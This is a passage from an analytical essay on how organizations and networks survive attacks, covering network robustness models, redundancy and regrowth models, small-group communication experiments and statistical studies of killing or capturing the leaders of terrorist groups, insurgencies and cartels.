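Doyle and colleagues supported this with model networks that had the same link counts but different wiring. In one, the best-connected nodes connected the center of the network, and in another they were at the edge. κ is the same for both, so the formulas of Cohen and colleagues would predict the same breaking point, but losing the best-connected nodes would do far more harm to the first. The formulas fail here because they assume random wiring, which is not how engineers build networks.

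This is a serious objection to the work of Cohen and colleagues, who described the Internet's physical structure by its link counts alone. It is less serious for the result of Albert and colleagues, who used an actual map of which networks connect to which. But each node on their map was an entire network run by a company, university or other organization, often with hundreds of routers. To remove one node, an attacker would have to disable all of that organization's equipment at once, and reaching the 3 percent threshold in the simulation would mean doing this nearly 190 times. The threshold therefore describes the map but is a poor guide to how easily anyone could break the Internet.

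Doyle and colleagues thought the Internet's more serious weaknesses lay in its protocols, the rules for exchanging data that all its machines share. A fault in a shared rule can be a common cause of failure, disabling many supposedly independent parts at once, and it would not appear on any map of nodes and links. Models based on removing nodes leave out such weaknesses, but Boyd's advice to attack what holds an enemy together allowed for them.

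The models also assume that the attacker has a complete and accurate map of the network. With such a map, the models can be used to find the lever points, at least for connection, which Holland thought no theory could do. An attacker whose map omits some hubs does much less damage. In the network where 1 percent of the nodes have 202 links, an attacker who finds every hub leaves only fragments. One who misses a tenth of the hubs leaves about 19 percent of the nodes connected, and one who misses half leaves about 75 percent. This fits Lambiotte's finding that incomplete data made attacks on decentralized criminal networks less effective. A movement that can't avoid having hubs may still be able to limit the damage by hiding some of them.

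Finally, these models leave out how a network responds to an attack. Albert and Barabási acknowledge that they studied only static damage, in which losing a node removes only that node and its links. In practice, a lost hub's traffic moves to other nodes, and if those fail under the extra load, the thresholds overstate how much damage the network can withstand. Repair has the opposite effect, because when an attacker has to remove 190 nodes one after another, the first may be back in service before the last is gone.

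## Models of redundancy and regeneration

Redundancy helps a target survive a single attack because the attack may miss some of the spare copies. During a long campaign, regeneration helps by replacing one year's losses before the next year's occur.

### Spare copies and common causes

Suppose an organization keeps ten copies of an archive, and an attack destroys each copy with probability 0.9. If the losses are independent, the attack destroys all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The archive therefore has a 65 percent chance of surviving, although each copy has only a 10 percent chance. With 20 copies the archive's chance rises to 88 percent, and with 44 copies to 99 percent.

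Now add a 30 percent chance of a common cause that defeats every copy, such as a flaw in the software that all of them need. With n copies, the chance of survival becomes

0.7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ),

which is 46 percent for ten copies, 61 percent for 20 and just under 70 percent for 50. It can never exceed 70 percent, however many copies the organization makes. After the first few dozen, it would do better to store some copies in a different way.

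Common causes of failure matter a great deal in practice. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, by Ford, Labelle and colleagues, examined a year of machine failures in Google's data centers. In that year, 37 percent of failures came in bursts, meaning that another machine failed within two minutes, compared with about 8 percent expected by chance.

They then used the failure records to model how long data would stay available. If machines failed independently, three copies would last about 2,700 times as long as two, and four would last about 2,000 times as long as three. With bursts of failures included, the gains were only 46-fold and 21-fold. Spreading copies across data centers helped more than adding copies. In the model, two copies in each of two data centers lasted 77 times as long as four copies in one, assuming that no single event would hit both centers.

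*Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems* (Nath, Yu and colleagues, 2006) examined failures among scattered web servers and research computers. Only about 1 percent of failures hit more than 15 machines at once, but these did most of the harm. In one test, deleting all the smaller failures from the record made no difference to how often data were unavailable. Past failures helped predict which machines would go down together in small failures, but gave little indication of which machines the next large one would hit.

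Nath and colleagues also compared two storage schemes. One split the data into 16 fragments, any eight of which could restore it, and the other kept four complete copies. The 16 fragments were unavailable about 30 times less often than the four copies when failures were independent, but about 100 times more often when failures were realistic. A large shock can easily disable more than half of a system's parts, and a system that needs half of them then stops working. By the same reasoning, a movement that needs eight of its 16 committees to act is more vulnerable to a large shock than one that can restart from any single committee.

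Nuclear engineers have measured common-cause failures for decades, because power plants rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that about 1 percent of the events in which a motor-driven pump fails to start disable two pumps together. If each pump in a pair fails once in a thousand tries and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million tries. The 1 percent raises this to about 20 times in a million. For failures with an environmental cause, such as heat, debris or vibration, the share that disable two pumps is about three times as high.

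American plants recorded 32.8 common-cause failures a year from 1997 to 2001 and 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020, which suggests that such failures can become much rarer. But these failures were accidents. An attacker will look for whatever weakness the copies share, so accident rates probably understate the danger from an attacker.

### Regrowth under attack

In 1969 the ecologist Richard Levins proposed a model of insect pests living in scattered fields. The insects in any one field eventually die out, but others arrive from elsewhere and start again. Let p be the share of fields, or patches, that the insects occupy. With an attacker added, the model is

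dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − (e + a)p.

The left side is the rate at which p changes. Each occupied patch sends out colonists at rate c, and a share 1 − p of them land on empty patches. Occupied patches lose their insects naturally at rate e, and the attacker clears them at the additional rate a. Occupancy settles where gains equal losses, at

p = 1 − (e + a)/c.

With c = 0.5 and e = 0.1 a year, the insects occupy 80 percent of the patches. An attack with a = 0.2 triples the rate of loss but only halves occupancy, to 40 percent. At a = 0.4, occupancy falls to zero.

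Every patch in this model is alike and none directs the others, so the insects are close to an ideal decentralized target. Below the threshold, the model supports step 4 of the argument, because the attacker can keep attacking forever without eliminating the insects. Above it, the insects die out even though they have no center.

An attack that only just reaches the threshold works very slowly. With 1,000 patches, an attack with a = 0.4 takes nearly 2,000 years to reduce the insects to a single patch, while one with a = 0.6 takes 28 years. If the attack stops with one patch left, the insects return to half their original occupancy in about 17 years, unless that patch dies out before it can spread, which has a probability of e/c, or one in five. If three patches are left, the chance that all of them die out this way is below 1 percent.

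The attacker can also make a share D of the patches permanently uninhabitable, in which case the insects survive only if 1 − D is greater than e/c. In the example, ruining 80 percent of the patches eventually eliminates even the insects in the untouched 20 percent, because too few colonists find a habitable patch. The decline may take many years, and ecologists call the losses still to come an extinction debt.

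Real patches also differ in quality. In some, called sources, a population more than replaces itself. In others, called sinks, it lasts only because immigrants keep arriving. A count of occupied patches includes the sinks, even though they will empty if the sources are lost. Regrowth can therefore depend on a few places even when the population is spread widely. For example, a movement with members in 50 towns may get nearly all its recruits from two of them.

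### A fixed share or a fixed number

Whether a population can outlast an attack also depends on how the attacker's toll changes as the population shrinks. The standard model of limited growth is the logistic equation,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K),

where N is the size of the population, K is the most its surroundings can support, and r is its growth rate when it is small and uncrowded. A small population adds few members because it has few to reproduce, and one close to K adds few because it is crowded. Growth is fastest at N = K/2, where the population adds rK/4 members a year. With K = 1,000 and r = 0.4, it can never replace more than 100 losses a year.

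An attacker who removes 110 members a year, whatever the size of the population, will therefore eliminate it, in about 40 years if it starts at 1,000. An attacker who removes members at a rate of 11 percent a year also starts by removing 110 a year, but removes fewer as the population shrinks, and the population settles at 725. This second attacker would need a rate of at least 40 percent to eliminate the population.

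The population can replace losses of 90 a year, so it falls from 1,000 to about 658 and stays there. But a bad winter or a second attacker might push it below 342, and then it can no longer replace 90 a year and dies out, even though the first attacker has changed nothing. An observer could watch the population hold steady at 658 for decades and have no warning of this. A population that loses a fixed share each year instead returns to its previous level from any size above zero.

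### Finding the last survivors

Removing a fixed number of targets takes more effort as the population shrinks, because the attacker has to find them first. An attacker searching places at random must check about 100 to find one survivor if one place in 100 is occupied, and about 10,000 if one in 10,000 is. Steady effort therefore removes a fixed share of the population, so each halving takes roughly the same effort, whether from 1,000 to 500 or from two to one.

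Scarcity alone doesn't make any individual safer. Under a steady random search, a survivor runs the same risk each year whether there are 1,000 others or one. A refuge forms when that risk falls. This may happen because the attacker turns to other business once the problem looks small, or because the easiest targets were found first and the survivors are the most cautious or remote. In the logistic example, the survivors can rebuild if the yearly rate of removal drops below 40 percent before the last of them is gone.

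Small populations can also fail without further help from the attacker. In the Allee effect, which takes its name from the American zoologist Warder Allee, growth per head falls as a population becomes small or sparse. Animals may not find mates, or there may be too few of them to hunt or defend themselves as a group. If the effect is strong, there is a minimum size, A, and the logistic equation becomes

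dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1).

When the population is below A, the last factor is negative, so the population shrinks even after the attack stops. If A is 50, an attacker who has reduced the population from 1,000 to 49 can stop attacking and the population will still die out. A refuge that holds 30 will only delay extinction.

Organizations may have a minimum size too. If a movement needs a printer, a treasurer and someone who knows the donors, five random survivors may well lack one of them. The minimum depends on how easily members can replace one another. If any member can learn any job, five may be plenty.

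A refuge favors the target, while the Allee effect favors the attacker, and the models can't predict which will prevail in a real case. The outcome depends on how the last few members behave and how hard they are to find. Both are difficult to measure while the target still has many members, and nearly as difficult when few remain.

### Networks that repair themselves

The thresholds for breaking up a network come from models without repair. In 2014 a group of physicists published a model in which failed nodes recover. A node that fails by itself returns after a fixed time. A node may also fail because too few of its neighbors are working, and then it returns much sooner but may fail again if they are still down. In one version, each of 100 nodes had ten neighbors and was at risk when four or fewer of them worked.

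For some failure rates, this network had two lasting states, one with about 70 percent of its nodes working and one with about 14 percent. It moved between them without any attack or outside repair. These jumps came from chance runs of failures or recoveries, which tend to average out in a large network. The average time in either state grew exponentially with the number of nodes, so a very large network that collapsed might never recover. Restoring the conditions under which it used to work may not be enough, because in that range of failure rates the network can stay in either state.

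Shocks that the network could absorb one at a time were much more dangerous when they came close together, because the later ones arrived before nodes had recovered from the earlier ones. This supports Warden's case for striking everything at nearly the same time, even against a network with no center.

The physicists compared their model with an Indian and an American stock index. Over ten years, the share of companies whose value had risen tended to be either high or low and spent less time in between. This is weak evidence, because a company whose share price has fallen has not stopped working, and the same news can move many prices without one company dragging down another. The switching also does not occur in every self-repairing network. *Network Risk and Forecasting Power in Phase-Flipping Dynamical Networks* (2014) reports that it fades as recovery times become more varied, and they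 probably are varied in most human organizations.

Restoring a network's links may not be enough to restart it. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), a review of the field, describes a two-step method that rebuilds the connections, then reactivates a few selected nodes so that the rest follow. Members of a broken movement might likewise regain contact but remain inactive for months until somebody calls a meeting.

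A fragmented network can be reconnected with fewer than half the links it originally had. Kumar, Kumari and Mishra (2025), in *Novel Rewiring Mechanism for Restoration of the Fragmented Social Networks after Attacks*, removed links from several networks until each had split into six to 15 pieces. An algorithm then reconnected the pieces, mostly by moving surviving links and adding a new one when the largest piece had none to spare. An artificial network of 500 nodes began with 1,865 links and ended in one piece with 831. A network of 1,133 email users at a Spanish university needed 2,234 links, a little over two fifths of its original number.

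This test favors repair. The attack removed links but no nodes, so nobody had to replace a lost member. The algorithm also had information about the whole network, whereas survivors of a real attack may not know who else is left. When Kumar and colleagues limited the resources for repair, the first three repairs reconnected about 80 percent of the email network's users, but there was no further progress until the final repair.

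The repaired networks were also weaker than the originals. The network that started with 1,865 links had 1,366 more than it needed to stay connected, and after repair it had 332 to spare. The algorithm also tended to attach the separated pieces to well-connected nodes, which reconnects a network quickly but leaves it more centralized and more dependent on its hubs if it is attacked again.

A network with a center can still be easy to repair, however. *Easily repairable networks* (2014) considers networks that carry a flow from a single source, where a new link in one place can replace a broken link in another. The designs with the lowest expected cost of repair after one break have exactly three levels of hierarchy. If breaks keep coming, the repairs themselves must be easy to repair, and the paper describes designs that can withstand any number of attacks for a modest increase in cost. The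 argument about paralysis leaves out networks like these, which are highly concentrated but also regenerate well.

### The total attacker

Redundancy without regrowth only delays destruction by a total attacker, and the delay may be short. Suppose the attacker destroys each remaining copy at a rate of 0.5 a year and nobody makes new ones. The last of ten copies survives an average of 5.9 years, the last of 100 survives 10.4 years, and the last of 1,000 survives 15. Each tenfold increase in copies adds less than five years. Extra copies add more time against an attacker who can destroy only a fixed number a year.

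Three copies under the same attack last 3.7 years on average if nobody replaces them. If the owner replaces a lost copy in an average of one week, as long as another survives to copy from, they last more than 3,700 years on average. The surviving copies give the owner time to replace the lost one, which restores the original number, so redundancy and regrowth together extend survival far more than either does alone.

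But the 3,700-year average assumes independent losses. If a common cause also destroys all three copies about once a century, the average drops to 97 years. Replacing lost copies in a day instead of a week would then raise it only to just under 100, because the common cause leaves nothing to copy. Ford and colleagues found the same pattern at Google. In their model of one storage scheme, cutting repair time by 10 percent reduced unavailability by 19 percent if failures were independent. With the bursts included, even a 90 percent cut in repair time reduced unavailability by only 6 percent.

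Regrowth also has to be nearly complete. *Predicting Lifetime of Dynamical Networks Experiencing Persistent Random Attacks* (2014) modifies the physicists' model of recovery so that some failures are permanent, and the share of living nodes gradually falls toward zero. If one failure in 100 is permanent, half the nodes are gone by the time a surviving node has failed 69 times. Such a network may recover promptly from every attack studied and still be shrinking, unless it also recruits new members.

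A total attacker therefore has two ways to defeat regrowth besides outpacing it. One is to destroy the seed stock, meaning whatever the target regrows from, such as breeding adults, the last good copy of an archive or the members who can train others. The seed stock may be small and kept in one place, even when the rest of the target is scattered.

The other is to destroy something that all the repairs need. Danziger and Barabási (2022), in *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks*, point out that communication systems need electricity and power grids need communications. They argue that there is limited evidence of failures in one network directly causing failures in another, but that repairing any network takes resources. If those resources come from another damaged network, both recover more slowly. In the Levins model, this is equivalent to lowering c for every patch at once. With e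 at 0.1, cutting c from 0.5 to 0.1 eliminates the insects even if nobody attacks an occupied patch.

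## Laboratory experiments with centralized and decentralized groups

The models of redundancy and repair assume that every node follows fixed rules, but people can invent better methods, ignore good advice and quarrel over who is in charge. How often they do this may depend on who can talk to whom. Around 1950, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began to test this by controlling which members of a small group could exchange messages.

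### Five people and a common symbol

Harold Leavitt, a doctoral student of the psychologist Alex Bavelas, ran the best-known of these experiments. He described it in full in his thesis, *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (1949), and published an article about it in 1951. He divided 100 students into 20 groups of five and gave each member a card showing five of six possible symbols. Only one symbol appeared on all five cards, and the group had to find it. The members sat behind partitions and passed written notes through slots until all five had signaled an answer.

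Leavitt created four layouts by opening and closing slots, and tested five groups in each. The wheel is a star, the circle is a ring and the chain is a line. In the Y, the person at the center writes to three others, one of whom relays notes to the fifth.

In any of these layouts, n people can solve the problem with 2(n − 1) messages. A group of five can do it with eight, using four to bring the information to one person and four to send out the answer. Leavitt calculated that the circle could also finish in three rounds of messages, the fewest possible for five people, if its members sent 14 messages in the right order, but real groups did not work like this.

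| | Wheel | Y | Chain | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct trial, in seconds (mean) | 32 | 35 | 53 | 50 |
| Fewest messages in a correct trial (mean) | 8.0 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| Errors in 15 trials (median) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Enjoyment of the job, out of 100 (mean) | 47 | 58 | 62 | 66 |

By the fourth or fifth trial, the wheel groups had usually settled into a routine in which the center collected the information, worked out the answer and sent it back. The circle groups never found a steady routine, and most of their members said afterward that the group needed a plan, but they enjoyed the work more than the wheel groups did. In the wheel, people in the center rated their job at 97 out of 100 on average, while the averages for the four outer positions ranged from 20 to 43. Enjoyment could matter a great deal to a movement that depends on volunteers, but Leavitt's sessions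 lasted about 50 minutes and nobody had the chance to quit.

The center was also a weak point. The five wheel groups made 49 errors, 34 of them in one group. The person at that group's center had misunderstood the notes, mistook ordinary information for answers and passed it on to everyone else. The group recovered after a few trials, but until then one person's confusion had disabled all five members, although nobody had been removed. The circle groups made the most errors but corrected 61 percent of them, the highest share for any layout.

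New methods may have spread more easily in the circle too. Some students realized they could save time by sending only the symbol missing from their card. This idea came up in two circle groups, and all five members of each adopted it. It also came up in 12 groups with other layouts, but only two of those adopted it fully. In one wheel group, a member who suggested it was ordered not to use it. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit Gerlach and Hine's claim that groups without a single leader are good at copying whatever works.

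Josiah Macy, Lee Christie and Duncan Luce made the messages unreliable in *Coding Noise in a Task-Oriented Group* (1953). Their groups had to find which marble they all had in common. This was easy with plain colors, but errors rose sharply when the experimenters switched to cloudy and streaked marbles, which different people described in different words. The circle groups learned to correct the confusion and made far fewer errors by the end, while the wheel groups improved much less. A likely reason is that people in a circle can compare descriptions with two neighbors, whereas two people on the rim of a wheel may use different words for the same marble and never find out.

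Boyd wanted to make an enemy act on bad information. The marble results suggest that a centralized group is more vulnerable to this, at least when the center cannot check the information it receives. The centralized wheel network did better on routine problems with clear messages.

### Coloring and agreement

Half a century later, the computer scientist Michael Kearns began running experiments with larger groups at the University of Pennsylvania. In *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, Kearns, Suri and Montfort gave each of 38 students control of one node in a network. Each student had to choose a color that none of their neighbors had chosen, and the group had only the minimum number of colors the network required. The students could not talk, and in most trials they saw only their neighbors' choices. They solved 31 of 38 trials within the five-minute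 limit, and half of the solved trials took 44 seconds or less.

Students solved 25 of the 26 trials on the four networks based on a ring. The plain ring took 144 seconds on average. Adding 20 random links across the ring cut this to 66 seconds, and a version with two highly connected leaders took 41. The other two networks had grown hubs by the rule that Albert and colleagues used, and students solved only six of 12 trials on them.

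The best and the worst results both came from networks with hubs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the ring-based networks needed two colors and the others needed three or four. When everyone could see the whole network, groups solved the ring-based networks faster but failed all four trials on the networks that had grown hubs. With more limited views, they solved six of eight trials on the networks that had grown hubs. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the full view may have overloaded people or distracted them from their own part of the problem.

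Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, made a cleaner comparison by using the same 18 networks for two tasks. In one, 36 students again had to pick colors different from their neighbors', while in the other they all had to agree on one of nine colors. They solved all 18 coloring trials and 17 of the 18 consensus trials within three minutes.

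The simplest network consisted of six tight clusters of six people, joined in a chain. The experimenters then replaced some links within clusters with links to random people, keeping the total number of links the same. More long-distance links made agreement easier and coloring harder. In the clustered networks, each cluster quickly agreed on a color and then spent most of the trial in a standoff with the others. An attacker who cut the long-distance links might therefore stop a group from agreeing on a common plan while leaving it able to divide up work locally.

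Judd and colleagues also measured how much each person influenced their neighbors and the final result. Influence depended only weakly on position in the network and varied between people more than position could explain. People who changed color less often had more influence, but in the consensus task, those who held out against most of their neighbors had less. Choosing targets by their number of links, as in the network models, might therefore miss the most influential people. However, these networks had no hub as dominant as the center of a wheel, and position probably matters more in networks that have one.

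An experiment that the same laboratory published in 2009 shows that a well-connected minority can decide a group's choice. Students had to agree on red or blue, and most of them would earn more if the group chose blue. In 27 trials, the experimenters gave the best-connected positions to the few who preferred red. The groups agreed in 24 of these trials, always on red. The minority had no formal authority and did not know that its positions were special.

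In another experiment, students built their own networks by buying links while they tried to agree. They succeeded in only 41 percent of trials, far below the usual rate. Although no one planned it, the networks relied heavily on a few central members, as in the models of network growth, and those members tended to use their position to earn more for themselves. When the experimenters gave the networks from failed trials to new students, the new students did even worse.

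### Simulated teams with and without a leader

A leader may help a group even without knowing more than anyone else. Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam (2023), in *The Dual Challenge of Search and Coordination for Organizational Adaptation*, drew this conclusion from computer simulations with no human subjects. Each simulated member learned by trial and error which actions worked, but the results also depended on what the others did. A good choice could therefore look bad because a colleague had changed actions at the same time.

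The simulations compared three arrangements. In a "crowd," members learned only from their own experience, and they often settled too early on a poor choice. In a flat team, members influenced one another's beliefs equally. This kept them exploring, but they struggled to stop even after finding a good combination. In a hierarchical team, a leader had more influence over the others' beliefs but no better knowledge and no power to control their actions. These teams reached a good result faster, though not always the best one.

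The leader's advantage came from steadiness, since influential members changed their actions less often and gave the others something stable to adjust to. Judd and colleagues similarly found that people who rarely changed color had more influence. If steadiness has the same effect in real organizations, a valuable leader could still be easy to replace, since a successor would need the group's attention more than special insight. A flat team might also be slow to recover from an attack even if it lost nobody essential, because its members would all be trying new things at once.

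### Losing a member during the task

None of these experiments with people removed a member or a link while the group was working, as an attacker would. In Leavitt's task, the effect of such a loss might not depend on the layout alone. If a circle lost one person, the other four could still communicate, but they might not have the information on that person's card. The remaining four cards would narrow the answer to two symbols, so the group would have to guess. If the lost member had already passed the information to a neighbor, the group could still find the answer, because it would have both a spare copy of the information and a spare path for sharing it. In a wheel that lost its center, the four survivors would each have a card but no way to share it.

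The subjects also had little reason to betray one another, since they usually wanted the same result and nobody was hunting them. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, a follow-up to Leavitt's work by Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon, describes the design as "stripped of the complexities" of large organizations. Layout probably affects the spread of errors, the adoption of new methods and the difficulty of reaching agreement in the same way outside the laboratory, because these effects don't depend on the puzzle being about symbols or colors. The sizes of the effects may differ, though. Fear could make people cling to a leader or stop them from sharing information at all, and a movement has months to reorganize, while the students had minutes.

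### Fruit flies in rings of nine

Experiments with animals can include losses that would be unacceptable with people. For *Stability via asynchrony in Drosophila metapopulations with low migration rates* (2006), Dey and Joshi kept fruit flies in groups of small populations linked by migration, much like the insects in Levins's model. Dey's doctoral thesis, *Experimental and Theoretical Investigation of the Dynamics and Stability of Single Populations* (2007), describes 12 rings of nine vials each, in which the flies had little food as larvae and plenty as adults. This diet made their numbers boom and crash, and the population in a vial often died out.

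Over 21 generations, the researchers moved 0, 10 or 30 percent of the females in each vial to the two neighboring vials. They used four rings of vials for each rate. With migration, an empty vial stayed empty until flies arrived from a neighboring vial.

The rings with 10 percent migration had the steadiest total numbers, even though the numbers in their individual vials fluctuated the most. Numbers in one vial were often growing while those in the next were shrinking. At 30 percent, numbers in the vials rose and fell together, and so did the total.

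A short calculation shows how much this can matter. If nine vials each vary with standard deviation σ, and the average correlation between pairs of vials is ρ, the variance of their total is

9σ²(1 + 8ρ).

If σ is 20 flies, the total has a standard deviation of 180 when all nine vials move together (ρ = 1) and 60 when they move independently (ρ = 0). A negative ρ lowers it below 60. Dividing a system into nine parts therefore protects it much less when the links between the parts make them fail together.

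The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for the overall benefit. With only four rings at each migration rate, the difference in the stability of the total populations narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), while the difference in how closely neighboring vials moved together was clear. The comparison with no migration is also harder to interpret. About a third of the isolated vials died out in each generation, and the researchers restarted each of these with eight flies, which may have synchronized them. The comparison between 10 and 30 percent migration doesn't have this problem. Dey also reproduced the main pattern in simulations with a general model of population growth, so it is probably not limited to fruit flies.

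In a separate experiment, reported in *Local perturbations do not affect stability of laboratory fruitfly metapopulations*, Dey and Joshi (2007) tested whether interfering with one part could change the whole. They added flies to the same vial in every generation. That vial became steadier, but the ring as a whole did not. This is weak evidence against Holland's idea that every adaptive system has lever points. Adding flies to a vial is much gentler than destroying it, and another vial or another kind of interference might have had more effect.

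## Statistical studies of killing or capturing leaders

Governments remove members of real organizations, often starting at the top, whereas Leavitt's experiments never removed anyone from a working group. Researchers use the term "decapitation" for killing, capturing or cutting off an opponent's top leaders. If the argument about paralysis is right, organizations that depend on a leader should collapse when they lose one, while looser ones should keep operating.

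### Three datasets

Jordan's first large study, from 2009, covers 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which governments targeted the leaders of terrorist groups. She summarized the results in 2011, after American commandos had killed Osama bin Laden, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?* Fifty-three percent of the groups that had lost leaders fell apart, while 70 percent of those that had never lost one were no longer active. Taken at face value, these figures mean that governments would have done better to leave the leaders alone.

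A group's age was the best predictor of whether it collapsed after losing a leader. Groups less than ten years old were the most likely to collapse, and those active for more than 40 years always survived. Groups with fewer than 100 members were also vulnerable, while those with more than 500 rarely collapsed. Religious and separatist groups collapsed less often than ideological ones, which included Marxists and white supremacists. But even ideological groups collapsed slightly less often if they had lost a leader than if they had not.

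Two studies in the spring 2012 issue of the journal *International Security* reached the opposite conclusion. In *Targeting Top Terrorists*, Bryan Price, an American army officer, studied 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008. He generally included only groups that had carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal. He dated each group from its first attack to its last, and considered it finished once two years had passed without another.

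Price used survival models, which medical researchers use to compare patients who receive a treatment with patients who do not. These models estimate a hazard, the rate at which the groups that still exist come to an end. Losing a leader multiplied the hazard by between 3.6 and 6.7, depending on how long he assumed the effect to last. In a further model, the multiplier depended on the group's age, t, in years:

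e^(2.17 − 0.073t).

Price estimates that a new group whose leader is killed or captured is about 8.8 times as likely to end as one that keeps its leader. The ratio falls to about 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after 20, by which time he thinks there may be no real effect left. He therefore agrees with Jordan that young groups are easier to break.

Jordan and Price disagree about group size and religion. Price's raw counts seem to support Jordan on size. Among groups that lost a leader, 36 of the 37 with fewer than 100 members had ended by 2008, compared with 39 of the 63 with 100 to 999 members. But Price found no significant difference between large and small groups in his survival models. He also found that religious groups generally lasted much longer than nationalist ones, but were almost five times as likely to end after losing a leader.

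The other 2012 study concerns insurgencies, which are usually larger than terrorist groups and more often hold territory. In *Does Decapitation Work?*, Johnston identified 118 attempts to kill or capture top insurgent leaders in a sample of 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Forty-six attempts succeeded. Governments were 32 percentage points more likely to defeat the insurgents in a year when they removed a leader than in a year when they tried and failed, and the war was 27 points more likely to end. Insurgent attacks and deaths from the fighting also fell, but these effects became clear only after Johnston adjusted for region and type of operation.

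### Why the answers differ

According to Price, Jordan counted a strike as successful only if the group collapsed within two years. Price considers this test too strict because a group might lose its best organizer and take five years to fail. The time limit can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because Johnston counted only victories in the same year and still found a large effect. Price also found a large effect when he assumed that the shock lasted only a year.

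A more important difference is in the comparison groups. Suppose 1,000 groups form at the same time. Each year, a tenth of the surviving groups end for reasons unrelated to their leaders. The police then catch the leaders of a tenth of the surviving groups that have not yet lost one, and this has no effect on when the groups end. After ten years, 45 percent of the roughly 416 groups that lost a leader have ended, compared with 79 percent of the roughly 584 that never lost one.

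The captures seem to have protected the groups only because groups that last longer have more time to lose a leader. A gap like the one between Jordan's 53 and 70 percent could therefore appear even if decapitation had no effect or helped governments somewhat. Jordan also compared groups of similar age, which reduces the bias. Price's models address it more directly by counting a group as having lost its leader only from the year of the loss.

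The results also depend on which groups are included. A dataset that includes groups which carried out one or two attacks and then vanished will contain many that ended before anyone targeted their leaders. Price excluded most of these short-lived groups. In his data, even the simple percentages show that groups that lost a leader ended more often, the opposite of Jordan's result. By 2008, 71 percent of the groups that lost a leader had ended (93 of 131), compared with 58 percent of those that did not lose one (44 of 76).

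However, Price's figures may exaggerate the effect. When a group is already falling apart, its members are more likely to inform on one another, so the police are more likely to catch its leader. When the group ends soon afterward, the capture appears to have caused its collapse. Governments may also pursue leaders hardest when a war is going badly, which would make decapitation look less effective than it is. Survival models can't remove either problem, because they treat the timing of each capture as given.

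Johnston compared successful attempts to kill or capture leaders with failed ones. The government had decided to strike in both cases, so whatever led to that decision should affect both in the same way. Luck often determined whether an attempt succeeded. Johnston recounts that in 1916 agents working for an American expedition poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank at least half the cup and became only slightly ill. If luck determines the outcome, the failed attempts show roughly what would have happened if the successful ones had failed.

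To test this, Johnston checked whether successes and failures took place in similar circumstances. The two groups were alike in type of government, wealth, army size, elevation and distance from the capital. Only the country's population differed noticeably. This is reassuring, but none of these measures describes the insurgents. A movement with careless security or many informers is easier to strike and probably easier to defeat, so some bias may remain. Raids on leaders' camps succeeded 64 percent of the time and bombs only 29 percent, which suggests that success depended on more than luck, but adjusting for the type of operation did not weaken the result.

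Failed attacks could also have caused the gap between successes and failures, if they angered people and strengthened the insurgents. Johnston therefore compared both successful and failed attacks with similar years without an attempt. Successful strikes raised the chance of government victory by about 29 percentage points, while failed ones had no detectable effect. These results give little support to warnings that attacks on leaders create martyrs, at least for attacks that missed.

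Of the three designs, Johnston's gives the best evidence about cause and effect, and it contradicts the view that decapitation is useless. But most of the removals he studied did not bring victory in the same year, so his study doesn't show that removing a leader normally wins a war. Algeria's Armed Islamic Group appears five times on his list of successful removals between 1992 and 2002, because it kept replacing the leaders it lost.

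His results also leave the effect of a group's age unclear. Jordan and Price found that older groups were harder to break, but in his data removing a leader raised the chance of victory by 28 percentage points in campaigns that had lasted up to ten years and by 45 points in longer ones. The figure for longer campaigns is based on only 27 observations, so a few different outcomes would change it considerably.

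Researchers also disagree because attacks are hard to count. Price notes that more than a third of the attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, a standard source, have no known perpetrator. Jordan gives a figure of five attacks in 2006 by al-Qaeda in Iraq, the forerunner of Islamic State. Craig Whiteside, who studies Islamic State, objects to that figure in Texas National Security Review's discussion of her later book. He has collected 1,104 statements from that year, almost all of them claiming at least one attack. Any conclusion about whether the group became more or less active after losing a leader could easily reflect errors in the count.

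### Presidents and drug lords

Johnston took his design from the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who had compared countries in which an assassin killed the national leader with countries in which an attempt failed. NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), a summary of their work, reports that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the year after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Assassinations of democratic leaders produced no substantial change in institutions.

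This fits the idea that a leader's death matters more when power is concentrated in that person. In a democracy, the law usually settles who comes next, and most officials can continue their work in the meantime. But even for autocracies, the result offers little evidence of paralysis. Even with the 13-point increase, many autocracies did not change course, and a country that becomes more democratic has not lost the ability to act. The data also predate the recent removals of leaders in Venezuela and Iran.

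Killing or capturing leaders is easier against drug cartels than against terrorist groups, but it does less harm to the organization. Price argues that decapitation works only if the leader is important to the organization and hard to replace, and that cartel leaders are easy to replace. Running a cartel is dangerous, but it pays so well that candidates keep coming forward. The leader of a terrorist group has to persuade people to risk their lives for a cause, which is a rarer skill. Price cites a leaked 2010 report by the American border agency that found no effect on the drug trade after cartels lost key leaders.

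Removing a cartel leader can sharply increase violence without stopping the flow of drugs. According to the Texas National Security Review discussion of their research on Mexico, Phil Williams and Paul Kan found that government strikes on cartel leaders created openings for rival organizations, some of them more violent than the original target. They use Richard Friman's idea of a vacancy chain, in which whoever fills the leader's place leaves another place empty, so a single removal can set off a series of moves. Rivals may then fight over territory, supply routes and customers.

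A government may therefore have succeeded in breaking up a cartel but failed to reduce murders or the supply of cocaine, or even made matters worse. The cartel is fairly centralized, but the trade around it is decentralized and can survive because new suppliers replace the ones that fail.

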